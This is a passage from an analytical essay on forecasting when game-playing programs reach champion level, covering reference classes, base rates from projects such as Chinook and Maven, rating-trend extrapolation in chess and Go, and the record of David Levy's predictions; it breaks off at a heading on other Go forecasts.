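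A forecaster therefore cannot avoid the reference class problem by calling the forecast a personal opinion. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a related argument, that we need to understand which objective considerations should constrain our degrees of belief. For bridge, this means giving reasons for preferring one set of past games to another.

Hans Reichenbach, who gave the reference class problem its classic statement, recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For bridge, the narrowest natural class is card games with hidden hands and partners who signal to each other, but there are no useful statistics on champion-level programs in that class. The forecaster has to widen it, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine whether to include poker by dropping the requirement for partners or Dota 2 by dropping the requirement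 for cards.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that standard statistical tools can reduce the problem across many simultaneous predictions but cannot solve it for any single one. An insurer with a million drivers can test whether age or postcode predicts accidents better, but a games forecaster has perhaps two dozen usable cases, spread over 70 years of changing technology.

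Forecasters can abuse this freedom by picking whichever example supports their view. Someone who expects programs to master bridge soon can cite the two years AlphaGo took, a sceptic can cite the 49 years chess took, and each can explain why the other's example is not comparable. Online forecasters call this "reference class tennis". The complaint is fair, because the two can argue this way indefinitely without learning anything about bridge.

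One remedy is for the forecaster to write down a rule before looking at the outcomes, such as "every game for which at least three people worked full time on a program", and accept every case that fits. This is only partly possible with famous games, because anyone who knows the subject already knows that AlphaGo succeeded quickly and chess programs took a long time, and can write a rule that gives the answer they want. It helps if someone else applies the rule, or if the forecaster asks whether they would have kept it if it had given the opposite answer.

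Kahneman's advice to use several classes is easier to follow. For a new board game without hidden information, recent focused projects and games of similar structure both suggest a short wait, so it matters little which class we use. For bridge, the two classes give different estimates, and the forecast should reflect the range between them.

The forecaster can also give each class a weight and state the similarities that justify it. Poker might get less weight than Diplomacy because bidding is a form of communication. A critic who thinks hidden cards matter more can change that one judgment and see how far the date moves. The weights remain subjective, but they reveal disagreements that stay hidden when each side simply names a favorite example.

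### How the cases get into the class

None of these remedies works if the list of cases is already biased. People remember Deep Blue and AlphaGo because the programs won, but few remember the years when Hex programs had not yet reached champion level, so a forecaster who lists games from memory will list mostly successes.

A list made before the outcomes were known is safer than one made afterward. One such list is the 16 games in the 1990 predictions by Allis and his colleagues, which range from Connect Four to Go. It includes bridge, which programs have still not mastered, and obscure games such as Awari that a modern forecaster might leave out. However, it is not a random sample, because it contains games that programmers of the time found interesting.

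Teams also choose their games, and promising early results attract money, as they did at IBM and DeepMind. Both effects inflate the success rate of past projects. Difficulty can attract teams too. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* says that StarCraft II became a target mainly because it was popular and hard for AI. A company looking for publicity wants a game that seems very hard but that its researchers privately think they can win, so the direction of the bias is clearer than its size.

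A last form of selection affects the new game itself. Bridge still needs a forecast in 2026 because decades of programming have not mastered it. Suppose programmers work on 50 easier games, each with a hazard rate of 20 percent a year, and 50 harder ones, each with a rate of 4 percent. The average rate at the start is 12 percent. After ten years, about five easier games and 33 harder ones remain unmastered, and their average rate is about 6 percent. A forecaster who applied the original 12 percent to one of these remaining games would be using about twice the rate the evidence supports.

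## What base rate do focused projects give?

At the start of 2014, a forecaster could name four focused projects that had reached champion level: Deep Blue in chess, Chinook in checkers, Logistello in Othello and Maven in Scrabble. A base rate requires dating all four by the same rule. The table below counts from when a team or person began work on the program, or on its direct predecessor, until the program first won a serious match or title against the best humans.

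| Program | Game | Start | End | Years | What stopped the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | chess | 1985 | 1997 | 12 | beat Kasparov |
| Chinook | checkers | 1989 | 1994 | 5 | took the man-machine title from Marion Tinsley |
| Logistello | Othello | 1992 | 1997 | 5 | beat Murakami |
| Maven | Scrabble | 1986 | 1998 | 12 | beat the world champion and the runner-up, who played as a team |

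A looser rule would produce very different dates. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2013 lecture on game programs, Sturtevant recounts how Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat Robert Nealey in 1962. IBM advertised Nealey as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's best players, although he did not win the state championship until 1966. Nealey won a rematch in 1963, and leading players beat the program easily in 1966. Writers still described checkers as a game that computers had mastered. A forecaster who accepted the 1962 win would have dated the success 32 years too early.

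### Chinook and Tinsley

In *One Jump Ahead*, Jonathan Schaeffer (2009) traces Chinook to a lunch in the winter of 1988, when two colleagues asked him what had become of computer checkers. He was then working on a chess program that had tied for first place in the 1986 computer world championship, but his main rivals had more money, people and computers. He had far less competition in checkers. The work began in 1989 and, by Sturtevant's count, took ten people and more than 200 computers.

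Chinook searched ahead much as chess programs did, at least 19 plies in 1994, but it also had a database of endings. The team worked backward from finished games to determine whether each of the 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces was a win, a loss or a draw. Whenever the search reached one of these positions, the program could use the exact result instead of an estimate. In many games, it could prove within ten moves by each side that it had at least a draw.

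In 1990 Chinook earned the right to challenge for the human world championship. The checkers federations refused to sanction a match, which led to a separate title, the World Man-Machine Championship. Tinsley, the human champion, had lost only three games in 42 years, according to Sturtevant. Tinsley beat Chinook in the first man-machine match, in London in August 1992, by four wins to two, with the other games drawn.

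The 1994 rematch began with six draws. Tinsley then resigned the match and the title because of poor health. A week later he learned that he had cancer, and he died eight months after that.

Chinook therefore became champion without winning a game in the match. It satisfies the rule because it took the title. Its six draws with Tinsley are good evidence that it was close to his level, but they do not show that it would have won the match. Chinook later defended the title twice, and a forecaster who waited for those matches would add a year or two to its five years.

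### Maven

A Scrabble program can store the whole dictionary and find every legal play, but it still has to judge which tiles to keep. Brian Sheppard, who wrote Maven, had it add the points for a play to an estimated value of the tiles left over. He mostly ignored the effect on the board, because an opening for a high score can help either player. In a 1998 game, Maven played CAVY for 24 points instead of ZANY for 32, because ZANY would have left it with worse tiles.

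Maven learned what tiles were worth by playing against itself. Sheppard says one day of this training took its evaluation from no knowledge to beyond the level of that era's human champions. He also had Maven simulate the next few turns about 1,000 times before choosing a play, and he wrote a separate search for the end of the game, where early versions made serious mistakes.

Sheppard began Maven in 1986, and that December it won eight of ten games in a tournament with an elite field, finishing second on a tie-break. Its next well-known test came in 1997, when it lost both games to Adam Logan, one of the best players in North America. In March 1998 it beat the world champion, Joel Sherman, and the runner-up, Matt Graham, by six games to three. That July it beat Logan by nine games to five.

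Maven's two victories in 1998 were not much stronger evidence than its 1986 tournament result. A player with an even chance in each game would win at least eight of ten, Maven's 1986 result, about 5 percent of the time. The same player would win at least 15 of 23, Maven's combined total in 1998, about 10 percent of the time. The main reason to prefer the later date is that the 1998 opponents were stronger than the 1986 field as a whole.

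### Why backgammon is not in the table

The rule fails for backgammon. In 1979 Hans Berliner's program BKG 9.8 beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, by seven points to one. A forecaster who applied the rule mechanically would record a success. But after reviewing the games, Berliner concluded that Villa had played better and the dice had favored the program, which had failed to find the best play in eight of the 73 positions where it had a choice.

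Gerald Tesauro of IBM began working on backgammon in the late 1980s. His program TD-Gammon learned from about 1.5 million games against itself. It estimated the game's result from each position, then compared this estimate with the one it made a turn later. If it estimated a gain of 0.2 points and a turn later estimated 0.6, it raised its estimate for the earlier position a little. At the end of the game, it used the actual result in place of the later estimate.

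In 1998 TD-Gammon played 100 games against the world champion, Malcolm Davis, and lost by eight points. Luck alone would typically have moved the total by about ten points if every game had been worth one, and many were worth more, so either side could have been stronger. Davis and Tesauro each analyzed the games and came to similar conclusions: the program might have played better than any human, apart from one terrible doubling decision.

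TD-Gammon probably reached champion level but never won the match that the rule requires. Sturtevant gives the project's length as eight years.

### From durations to a yearly chance

The simplest model gives every project the same constant hazard rate, h. If success can come at any moment, the chance that a project is still unfinished after t years is e^(−ht). A project that succeeds after t years therefore contributes h × e^(−ht) to the likelihood of the data, and an unfinished one contributes only e^(−ht). For s successes in a total of T project-years, these factors multiply to

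h^s × e^(−hT),

which is largest when h = s/T. The best estimate is the number of successes divided by all the years worked, including the years of projects that did not succeed.

The four projects in the table took 34 years in total, so h = 4/34 = 0.118, or about 12 percent a year. The median time to success is ln 2/h = 0.693/0.118, or 5.9 years. Counting backgammon as a success after eight years changes h to 5/42 and the median to 5.8 years. Counting it as unfinished after eight years changes h to 4/42 and the median to 7.3 years.

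The four projects lasted 8.5 years on average. The median in the model is shorter because a constant hazard rate implies many quick successes and a few very long projects. Under this model, 44 percent of projects succeed in under five years, but none of the four did. If the true rate were 0.118, four projects would all last at least five years about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that new projects need some time before they have a real chance of success.

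A forecaster could allow for this by assuming that no project can succeed in its first three years. The rate after that becomes 4/22, or 0.182, and the median rises to 6.8 years. But under this assumption, a Go project started in January 2014 would have had no chance of winning by March 2016, when AlphaGo won, compared with a 23 percent chance under the constant rate. With only four cases, the simpler model is safer, though its figures for the first year or two are somewhat too high.

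### Efforts that had not succeeded by 2014

The table contains only successes, and bridge is its clearest omission. In 1998 the program GIB began to dominate computer bridge and played 14 deals against the world champions Zia Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg. It lost narrowly, with the result in doubt until the last hand. Mahmood had offered £1 million in 1990 for a program that could beat him, but withdrew the offer when a serious challenger appeared. No program would have won the money by 2013, when Sturtevant still judged people better than programs at bridge and expected this to continue for some time.

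Counting bridge as unfinished from 1998 to 2014 adds 16 project-years and no success. The rate falls to 4 successes in 50 project-years, or 0.080 per project-year, and the median time to success rises to 8.7 years.

This is slightly unfair to bridge, because its 16 years cover several programs by different people, while chess counts only the 12 years of the team that won. If only the work on GIB up to 2001 counts, bridge contributes three years instead of 16 and the median is 6.4. But the forecaster has left out other unsuccessful projects, such as the chess machines before Deep Blue, and including them would raise the median again.

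Poker's effect on the base rate depends on which form of the game is the target. Sturtevant describes the University of Alberta's poker project as ongoing after about 20 years. Its program Polaris narrowly lost a match at two-player limit hold'em in 2007 and beat a team of experts at the same game in 2008. If this counts as champion level at limit hold'em after about 15 years, adding it to the four successes and bridge gives a rate of 5/65 per year and a median of 9.0 years. If the target is no-limit hold'em, the more popular form, the project was still unfinished after 20 years, which gives 4/70 per year and a median of 12.1 years.

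### Go and the Fifth Generation project

The ICGA Journal (2002) notes that the Japanese government included a Go program in its Fifth Generation project, yet the best Go programs were still only at intermediate amateur level in 2002. According to the Japanese organization JIPDEC, the whole project lasted 11 years from fiscal 1982 and cost about 54 billion yen. Because those figures cover more than Go, the project may not have been a large, failed attempt at Go.

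That money was for developing a new kind of computer for processing knowledge, not for Go. JIPDEC's account also covers systems for legal reasoning, genetic data, chip design and natural language. In *The Role of Massive Parallelism in Parallel Inference Applications*, Nitta and Wong describe a prototype computer that the researchers evaluated with applications from various domains.

The project produced a Go program called GOG. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, describes it in *Go Playing Game System "GOG"(The Sequential Version)* as an attempt to simulate how a human player thinks, and calls Go a suitable research subject for its technology. A later version ran on the project's parallel computers. ICOT's *Go Playing Game System "GOG"(The Parallel Version)* claims that a new technique made it considerably stronger, but gives no rating. *Joseki Search, Parallel Computation and Computer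 Go*, Shyu's doctoral thesis at the City University of New York, says that a strong Go program was one of the project's original goals, but that the project later dropped this goal.

This does not amount to ten years of focused work on Go. If it did, adding it to the four successes and bridge would give 4/60, or 0.067, and a median of 10.4 years. A forecaster should leave GOG out of the main estimate and use these figures only to test how much one doubtful case can change the result.

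### The Ing Prize

The Ing Prize, which a Taiwanese sponsor offered for computer Go, was an incentive rather than a project. Smart Games, Go programmer David Fotland's company, lists a top prize of NT$40 million, about $1.6 million, for beating a top professional in a best-of-seven match. Smaller prizes were offered for winning with a head start, and the program Handtalk won those for 14 and 12 extra moves in 1995 and for ten in 1997. The Taipei Times (2006) reported that the top prize was unclaimed when the offer expired in 2000.

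Programs were nowhere near winning the large prize. computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships* reports that the program Wulu beat 13 rivals that year, then lost all three games to local youngsters despite a nine-stone head start. Programmers could realistically hope only for the prize for winning the computer tournament, which was about $5,000 in 1998 according to computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup*. The large prize paid out only after a program succeeded, so it could not fund staff or hardware along the way.

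Counting the prize as a failed project lasting several years would therefore be a mistake. The people who competed for it are harder to exclude. Zhixing Chen, who wrote Handtalk, worked for years on strong Go programs, and one dedicated person is enough to make a focused project. The ICGA Journal counts more than 50 programs that had entered Go tournaments by 2002. If each represented two years of focused work, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would add 100 project-years. Together with the four successes and bridge, this gives a rate of 4/150 per project-year and a median of 26 years.

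Most of those programs probably do not belong in the class, since many were hobby or commercial products built with no plan to reach champion level. But the forecaster's rule for which programs to include matters more than any decision about bridge or GOG. One defensible rule requires either several full-time people or a program that had already come close to the best humans. This rule includes bridge, because of GIB's narrow loss in 1998, and excludes the Go programs of the 1990s.

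The calculation also assumes that a team's decision to stop is unrelated to its prospects, but people often give up because they see little chance of success. If the unfinished projects had worse prospects than average when they stopped, a yearly chance based on the years they were active will be too high for their games.

### How much the dates matter

The estimate of 8.7 years, from the four successes and bridge, also depends on the start and end dates chosen for each case. The alternatives below change those dates but keep the same five cases.

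| Change to the dates | Calculation | Chance per year | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4/50 | 0.080 | 8.7 years |
| Maven succeeded in 1987 and Logistello in 1995 | 4/37 | 0.108 | 6.4 years |
| Maven started in 1983 and Logistello in 1991 | 4/54 | 0.074 | 9.4 years |
| Deep Blue left unfinished in 1997 | 3/50 | 0.060 | 11.6 years |

Maven and the Othello programs were probably strong enough to beat the best humans before they played the matches that showed it. If Maven was already at champion level in 1987, its project took one year, and the next 11 were mostly a wait for suitable opponents. Logistello may have been ready two years before it played Murakami. Using both earlier dates lowers the median by more than two years.

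The starting dates are uncertain too. Sheppard began working on a Scrabble program in 1983, three years before Maven, and Sturtevant says his effort lasted 14 years. Buro made his first Othello experiments in 1991. Counting from the earliest work on each program raises the median to 9.4 years.

The last row applies the stricter standard of a demonstrated lead over many games, which Deep Blue never met.

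The right dates depend on what the forecaster wants to predict. A forecast of a public victory should include the wait for a match, because the new program may have to wait too. A forecast of when a program will be able to win should use the earlier dates for Maven and Logistello. Dating past successes by their public matches but judging a new program by its strength in private tests would be inconsistent.

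### Adding the later games

By 2026 the forecaster could add three more successes: AlphaGo after about two years, Carnegie Mellon's work on poker after 12, and Stratego after perhaps five. The StarCraft II and Diplomacy projects stopped after 3 years and the Dota 2 project after 2.5, all without showing champion-level play under full rules. Work on bridge was still unfinished after 28 years.

| Cases counted | Successes | Project-years | Chance per year | Median |
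|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven successes only | 7 | 53 | 0.132 | 5.2 years |
| with StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy | 7 | 61.5 | 0.114 | 6.1 years |
| with bridge, 1998–2026 | 7 | 89.5 | 0.078 | 8.9 years |

The last figure is almost the same as the 8.7 years available in 2014. If Stratego took ten years instead of five, the median would be 9.4. How we treat the three projects that stopped early matters more. If their restricted wins and near misses count as successes, the full list gives 10/89.5, and the median falls to 6.2 years.

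The base rate has stayed stable even though AlphaGo finished in a sixth of the time that Deep Blue needed, because a fast project still adds only one success to the total, and each further year without a champion bridge program adds another year of failure.

### Have projects become faster?

A fairer test separates the old projects from the new ones. Six projects began in roughly the last dozen years: AlphaGo, the work on Stratego, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy, and NukkAI's work on bridge, which lasted four years up to its 2022 match. Together they had two clear successes in about 19.5 project-years, a rate of 0.103 a year, which implies a median time to success of 6.8 years. For the older projects and bridge up to 2014, the rate is 0.080 a year and the median is 8.7 years.

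The newer rate is higher, but chance could easily explain the difference. At the old rate, 19.5 project-years would produce 1.6 successes on average, and two or more about 46 percent of the time.

If the restricted results in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy also count, the newer projects have five successes in 19.5 years, which implies a median time to success of 2.7 years. At the old rate, the chance of five or more successes in that time would be about 2 percent. Much of this apparent speedup comes from accepting an easier target for the new games than for the old ones, so it is weaker evidence of faster progress than the 2 percent figure suggests.

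Faster computers, published methods and, for several teams, more people and money probably sped up progress, but there are too few cases to tell by how much. Even if the true rate had doubled to 0.16, the newer projects would still have had about a 40 percent chance of two or fewer clear successes.

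## How far can a trend in playing strength be extrapolated?

The base rate uses only the dates when each project started and succeeded. A forecaster who also knows how strong the programs were between those dates can measure how fast they were improving and extrapolate to when they will match the best humans. This worked very well in chess. In Go, two people made extrapolations three years apart from much the same record of playing strength, and their predicted dates differed by about nine years.

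### Why chess was so regular

In 1982 Ken Thompson reported matches in which his chess machine Belle played against itself, with one side searching one ply deeper than the other. He tested depths from three to eight plies in five matches of 20 games. The four-ply version scored 16 out of 20 against the three-ply version, and the five-ply version scored 14.5 against the four-ply version. By the Elo formula, these scores correspond to leads of about 240 and 170 points. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the average gain as 246 points per ply, with no sign that it shrank at greater depths.

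The gain of 246 points per ply connected playing strength to computer speed. If each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 5.5, searching one ply deeper takes about two and a half doublings of speed, so each doubling adds about 100 points. If speed doubles every 18 months, a program gains about 67 points a year even if its author doesn't improve it.

Ken Thompson did not expect each extra ply of search to keep adding 246 rating points. He later recalled that Belle was rated about 2300 when it searched eight plies, and that he had expected a machine searching 12 or 13 plies to compete for the world title. At 246 points per ply, two more plies would have brought Belle to about 2800. His estimate of four or five more plies to reach the same rating implies a gain of 100 to 125 points per ply. The estimate was good, since Deep Blue searched about 13 plies before special extensions.

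Other programmers repeated the experiment up to 1997 and found gains of 195 to 232 points per ply. Heinz objected that nearly all of these matches were too short to show whether the gain shrinks as depth increases. If the deeper version scores 15 out of 20, its true expected score could be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent, a lead of 40 to 480 points. Heinz estimated that each match would need at least 1,000 games, so he had the commercial program Fritz 6 play more than 17,000 games against itself at depths of 5 to 12 plies. As the depth increased, the side searching one ply deeper won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same.

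Modern programs also gain less from each doubling of computing power as they get stronger (Hippke 2021, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*). In one series of tests, Stockfish 8 gained about 310 rating points from a doubling of speed at the slowest setting and 32 points from a doubling at the fastest.

Despite these diminishing returns, the ratings of chess programs rose fairly steadily from year to year, probably because better software and larger budgets compensated. AI Impacts found one notable jump, in 2008, equal to about four years of progress at the usual rate. The steady rise allowed Russell and Norvig to reach their forecast of 1997 by extending the trend in ratings since 1965. Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard this forecast as an exception to the generally poor record of predictions about AI, perhaps because its target was unusually specific.

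The forecast was also somewhat lucky. It was exactly right about the date of a match victory, but nine years early about when a machine would top the rating list that AI Impacts used. The forecast date also depended on the choice of data. David Levy extrapolated from the ratings for 1967 to 1985 and got 1994, according to Whitley (1993).

### Computing power and ratings

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured how closely the strength of game programs followed their computing power. (The lead author is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Ken Thompson, who built Belle.) Their chess data run from 1957 to 2019 and come from games against people up to 2006 and from the computer world championship after that. For Go, they worked out each program's rank from its human opponents' ranks and the handicap stones it received, then converted the rank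 to an Elo rating. They had enough data on the computing power of Go programs only from 1990 onward.

They then fitted a straight line relating each program's rating to the logarithm of its computing power.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs or results in the fit | 31 | 104 |
| Average gain per year | 38 points | 84 points |
| Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 points | 246 points |
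| Share of variation in ratings explained | 88% | 49% |
| Typical error of the line | 180 points | 396 points |

Although the two games are quite different, their gains per tenfold increase in computing power are very similar. In chess, computing power grew by 38 percent a year, a factor of 10^0.14. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that growth would give 0.14 × 242, or about 34 points a year, most of the 38 that programs actually gained.

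In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) similarly attributes the rise of chess programs to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and especially a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. By this fit, those seven tenfold increases would be worth about 1,700 points, compared with the roughly 2,050 points between a beginner's rating of 800 and Kasparov's 2851.

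The typical errors matter more to a forecaster than the share of variation explained. In both games, the typical error equals nearly five years of progress at the average rate. If computing power is measured in positions per second, the chess trend line gives Deep Blue a rating of 1,078 + 242 × log10(200,000,000), or about 3,087. That is almost 240 points above Kasparov's rating, yet Deep Blue beat him only narrowly. By the same line, a machine about a tenth as fast would have equaled him.

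A close fit between chess ratings and computing power does not show that computing power raised the ratings, because any two quantities that both rise over several decades will be closely correlated. Chess ratings would also correlate closely with the price of a cinema ticket. A standard check is to compare changes instead of levels, to see whether ratings rose more when computing power rose more.

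Thompson and colleagues ran this check in an appendix. In Go, the gain per tenfold increase in computing power fell slightly, to 209 points, but computing power explained only 24 percent of the variation in the changes. In chess, the gain fell to 93 points, and computing power explained 3 percent of the variation. The check is strict because it doesn't count delayed gains, and programmers may need several years to make full use of a faster machine. Still, the results give little support for using the chess line to predict the next year's improvement.

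Thompson and colleagues argue that more computing causes better performance because engineers have shown this by direct experiment, and because the owners of these systems would not have paid so much for hardware if it did not help. Their causal claim does not rest on the regression. Ken Thompson's matches are this kind of experiment, because the two sides differed only in search depth. It is therefore reasonably certain that faster machines made chess programs stronger.

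Hardware's share of the total improvement is far less certain, because programmers were improving their software over the same years. A regression on computing power alone will count much of the software's contribution as the hardware's, so the 88 percent does not measure how much of the progress spending on hardware alone could have bought. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 PC would have played at Kasparov's level. On that estimate, better software could have replaced all of Deep Blue's special hardware.

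The Go figure is also an average over very different periods. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* reports that extra processing power had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. Extra power became useful again with Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers could easily spread over many processors. A forecaster in 2005 who expected 246 points from every tenfold increase in processing power would have been wrong until somebody found a new method.

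### Two dates for Go

In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would pass the best humans around 2015. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs had recently been improving by about one dan a year. He thought that if this continued, they might beat the world champion around 2024. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

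Zen, one of the two strongest Go programs of the time, rose on the online server KGS from 1 dan in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. One version was already at 6 dan in March 2012, according to *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), a discussion on a Go forum. In a forum poll on how long programs would need to reach a steady 7 dan, 22 of the 27 voters said less than two years. Zen did not reach the 7 dan range until January 2016, and then only briefly.

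To turn a rank into a date, a forecaster also has to know how far a 4 dan or 6 dan amateur is from the world champion. Professionals have their own scale of nine grades, which are much closer together than amateur ranks. computer-go.info assumes that a professional grade is worth a third of a handicap stone and that the highest, 9 dan, equals a 9 dan amateur. On that assumption, Zen was five amateur ranks below the top professional grade in 2011. Counting every professional grade as a full rank makes the distance much longer, because a 6 dan amateur would then have ten ranks to climb, one amateur and nine professional.

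The table shows the dates that different assumptions would have given. These are reconstructions, because we cannot tell from a date alone how Yamashita or Bostrom calculated it.

| Starting point | Ranks still to gain | Ranks per year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, 4 dan | 5 | 1.5, as in 2009–2011 | 2014 |
| 2014, 6 dan | 3 | 1 | 2017 |
| 2014, 6 dan | 10 | 1 | 2024 |
| January 2016, 7 dan | 2 | 0.26, as since March 2012 | 2023 |

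The first row comes within a year of Yamashita's date, and the third row matches Bostrom's. The difference between 2017 and 2024 comes entirely from the assumed gap in strength. At one dan a year, Bostrom's estimate of a decade implies a gap of about ten dan, though he may have reached it differently, for example by expecting progress to slow near the top.

The last row shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of years. In January 2016, two months before AlphaGo's match with Lee, a forecaster who extrapolated the most recent trend would have expected to wait until late 2023. Brundage points out that if Yamashita had repeated his calculation in about 2015, the slowdown would probably have led him to choose a later date.

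The slowdown was also hard to measure. CGOS, a server on which Go programs played each other, was a useful source, but it was out of operation from 2012 to 2015 (Yamashita 2020, *CGOS max rating graph*). Games against people were a poor substitute. At the end of 1997, three Taiwanese trainee professionals each gave the program Handtalk an 11-stone handicap, and one of the trainees won. From this, computer-go.info infers that Handtalk was probably between 7 kyu and 5 kyu, both below 1 dan. The site also combines ranks from different national systems, and it combines programs that ran on hardware ranging from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's large cluster.

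Yamashita's forecast was only one year too early, but this is weak evidence that his method was sound. The small teams whose progress he extrapolated fell well behind his projection after 2012, and a large company then closed the gap. If DeepMind had chosen another game, his forecast would probably have been several years too early and Bostrom's a few years too late.

### How new investment breaks a trend

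A trend in playing strength shows what people achieved with the money and staff they had at the time. Anyone who extends it assumes that money and staff will keep growing at about the same rate. A new team with a large budget can break that assumption by adding several years' worth of that growth at once.

DeepMind had 53 times as many CPUs as the largest earlier Go program Brundage could find. The computing power of Go programs doubled about every year, so a 53-fold increase would have taken almost six years on trend. At 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a 53-fold increase adds 246 × log10(53), or roughly 420 points. This estimate may be too high, since Christiano allowed only one stone, about 230 points, for AlphaGo's extra hardware. It could also be too low, because it leaves out AlphaGo's GPUs.

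More staff can have a similar effect. One programmer may need three years to test three promising ideas, while a large team can test all three in one year. Brundage argued that people should always have expected Go programs to improve faster than the trend set by small teams if somebody invested substantial new effort, data and hardware.

Such a gain is hard to repeat, because a second gain of the same size would require 53 times as much hardware again, about 2,800 times the original amount. Progress should therefore return to its old rate unless the team also finds better methods, as DeepMind did.

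Progress looks smoother in chess than in Go partly because investment in chess grew more gradually. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the machines used for chess rose until 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell. In Go, costs jumped when the MoGo team turned to supercomputers in 2008 and again with AlphaGo in 2016. Russell and Norvig's date for chess therefore depended on somebody paying for a machine like Deep Blue. If IBM had refused to pay, chess ratings would probably have fallen below their trend line for a few years.

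### How fast the error grows

Even without new investment, a trend forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) worked out how quickly forecasts lose reliability for technologies whose costs fall at an uneven but roughly constant percentage rate. Their model can be applied directly to Elo ratings, because a steady gain in Elo follows a straight line, as the logarithm of cost does when cost falls by a steady percentage.

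In the simple form of the model, each year's gain is an average rate plus a random amount with standard deviation σ. The forecaster estimates the average rate from m past years and extends it τ years into the future. Two errors then build up. The random amounts in the future years add a variance of σ² each, or σ²τ in total. The estimated rate is also slightly wrong, with a variance of σ²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year. After τ years the mistake is τ times as large, so its variance is τ² times as large. Together,

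forecast variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m).

Suppose the best program is 500 points below the best human, and over the last ten years its yearly gains have averaged 50 points with a standard deviation of 50. At that rate it would reach the human level in year 10, and in year 5 it should still be 250 points short. The variance of the year 5 forecast is 50² × (5 + 25/10), or 18,750, so the standard deviation is about 137 points. To be at the human level in year 5, the program would have to do 250/137, or 1.83, standard deviations better than expected, and the chance of that is about 3 percent.

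| Year | Expected gain | Standard error | Chance of reaching human level if σ = 50 | Chance if σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 137 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 500 | 224 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 750 | 306 | 79% | 66% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 387 | 90% | 74% |

(The standard errors are for σ = 50 and double if σ is 100.)

The range of likely dates extends further after the central date than before it. With σ = 50, the program has a 10 percent chance of reaching the human level by year 6, four years before the central date, and a 90 percent chance by about year 20, ten years after it. If the forecaster knew the true average rate, the chance by year 15 would be 90 percent instead of 79. With a record of only three years instead of ten, the chance by year 15 falls to about 70 percent.

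These figures are slightly too low for a forecast of the first crossing. The model allows strength to fall as well as rise, so a program could pass the human level in year 8 and be below it again in year 10, whereas its developers could keep the stronger version. If the average rate is known and strength is measured continuously, counting every earlier crossing raises the chance of a first crossing by year 10 from 50 to 56 percent.

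The model's larger weakness is its assumption that future years will vary as past years did. Zen's rank rose by two, one and one in the three years to 2012, an average of 1.33 with a standard deviation of about 0.58. From this, the model predicts a gain of 5.3 ranks over the next four years, with a standard error of 1.8. Zen gained about two. Under the model, a gain that small had only about a 3 percent chance, although three years of data are too few to take the exact figure seriously. The model treats each year's gain as independent, so it underestimates the chance of a long run of poor years, which is what happens when a method is running out of improvements.

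The model also leaves out the possibility that a new team will take up the game. In the 500-point example, a gain of 420 points in one year would be more than seven standard deviations above the average, which makes it practically impossible under the model. A forecaster can add this possibility separately. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a well-funded team will start work and add 250 points to the trend by year 5. The program's chance of reaching the human level by then is 50 percent with such a team and 3 percent without one. The overall chance is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 3, or about 12 percent, four times what the trend alone would give.

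## How accurate have expert forecasts about games been?

Many experts have predicted when programs would master a game without using a record of past strength, which trend extrapolation requires. David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion who has worked on game programs for most of his adult life, did this for both chess and Go. He says he picked the right year for chess, but he was 19 years off for Go.

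### Levy's two forecasts

In 1968 Levy bet John McCarthy and Donald Michie, two leading AI researchers, £500, more than half a year's salary, that he would not lose a chess match to a computer within ten years. He won that bet and another covering five more years. Not long afterwards, as he recounts in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, he published an article in which he predicted that a program would first win a match against a reigning world champion in 1997.

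Levy's bets were easier to get right than his forecast of 1997, which required the exact year, because he would have won the bets whether machines had needed 16 years or 60. The evidence that he forecast 1997 is also less secure than it looks, because it is his own recollection from 2016, 19 years after the event. Whitley reported in 1993 that Levy's extrapolation from ratings up to 1985 had given 1994. These may be two separate calculations, or Levy may have expected the match victory to come a few years after the ratings crossed. Whitley's report deserves more trust than Levy's recollection because someone other than Levy published it before the event.

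Levy also predicted, correctly, that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. From then on he often said that programs would not reach champion level until about 2035. One reason was that a Go player has 361 possible opening moves, compared with 20 in chess. The other was that strong Go players find it hard to explain their judgments. They will say that one side has better "shape", but they cannot define the term or put a number on it, and Levy did not see how programmers could make rapid progress without getting that knowledge from the experts.

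He admitted the error in February 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui and a month before it played Lee Sedol. He said he had not allowed for Demis Hassabis deciding to take up Go.

Levy originally assumed that somebody would have to put the experts' knowledge into words. Monte Carlo tree search removed that requirement in 2006, and he made another mistake by keeping his date. If he first gave it in about 1994, he expected a wait of 41 years, but the real wait was 22. In 2014 the same date was still 21 years away, and the real wait was two.

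### Other dates for Go

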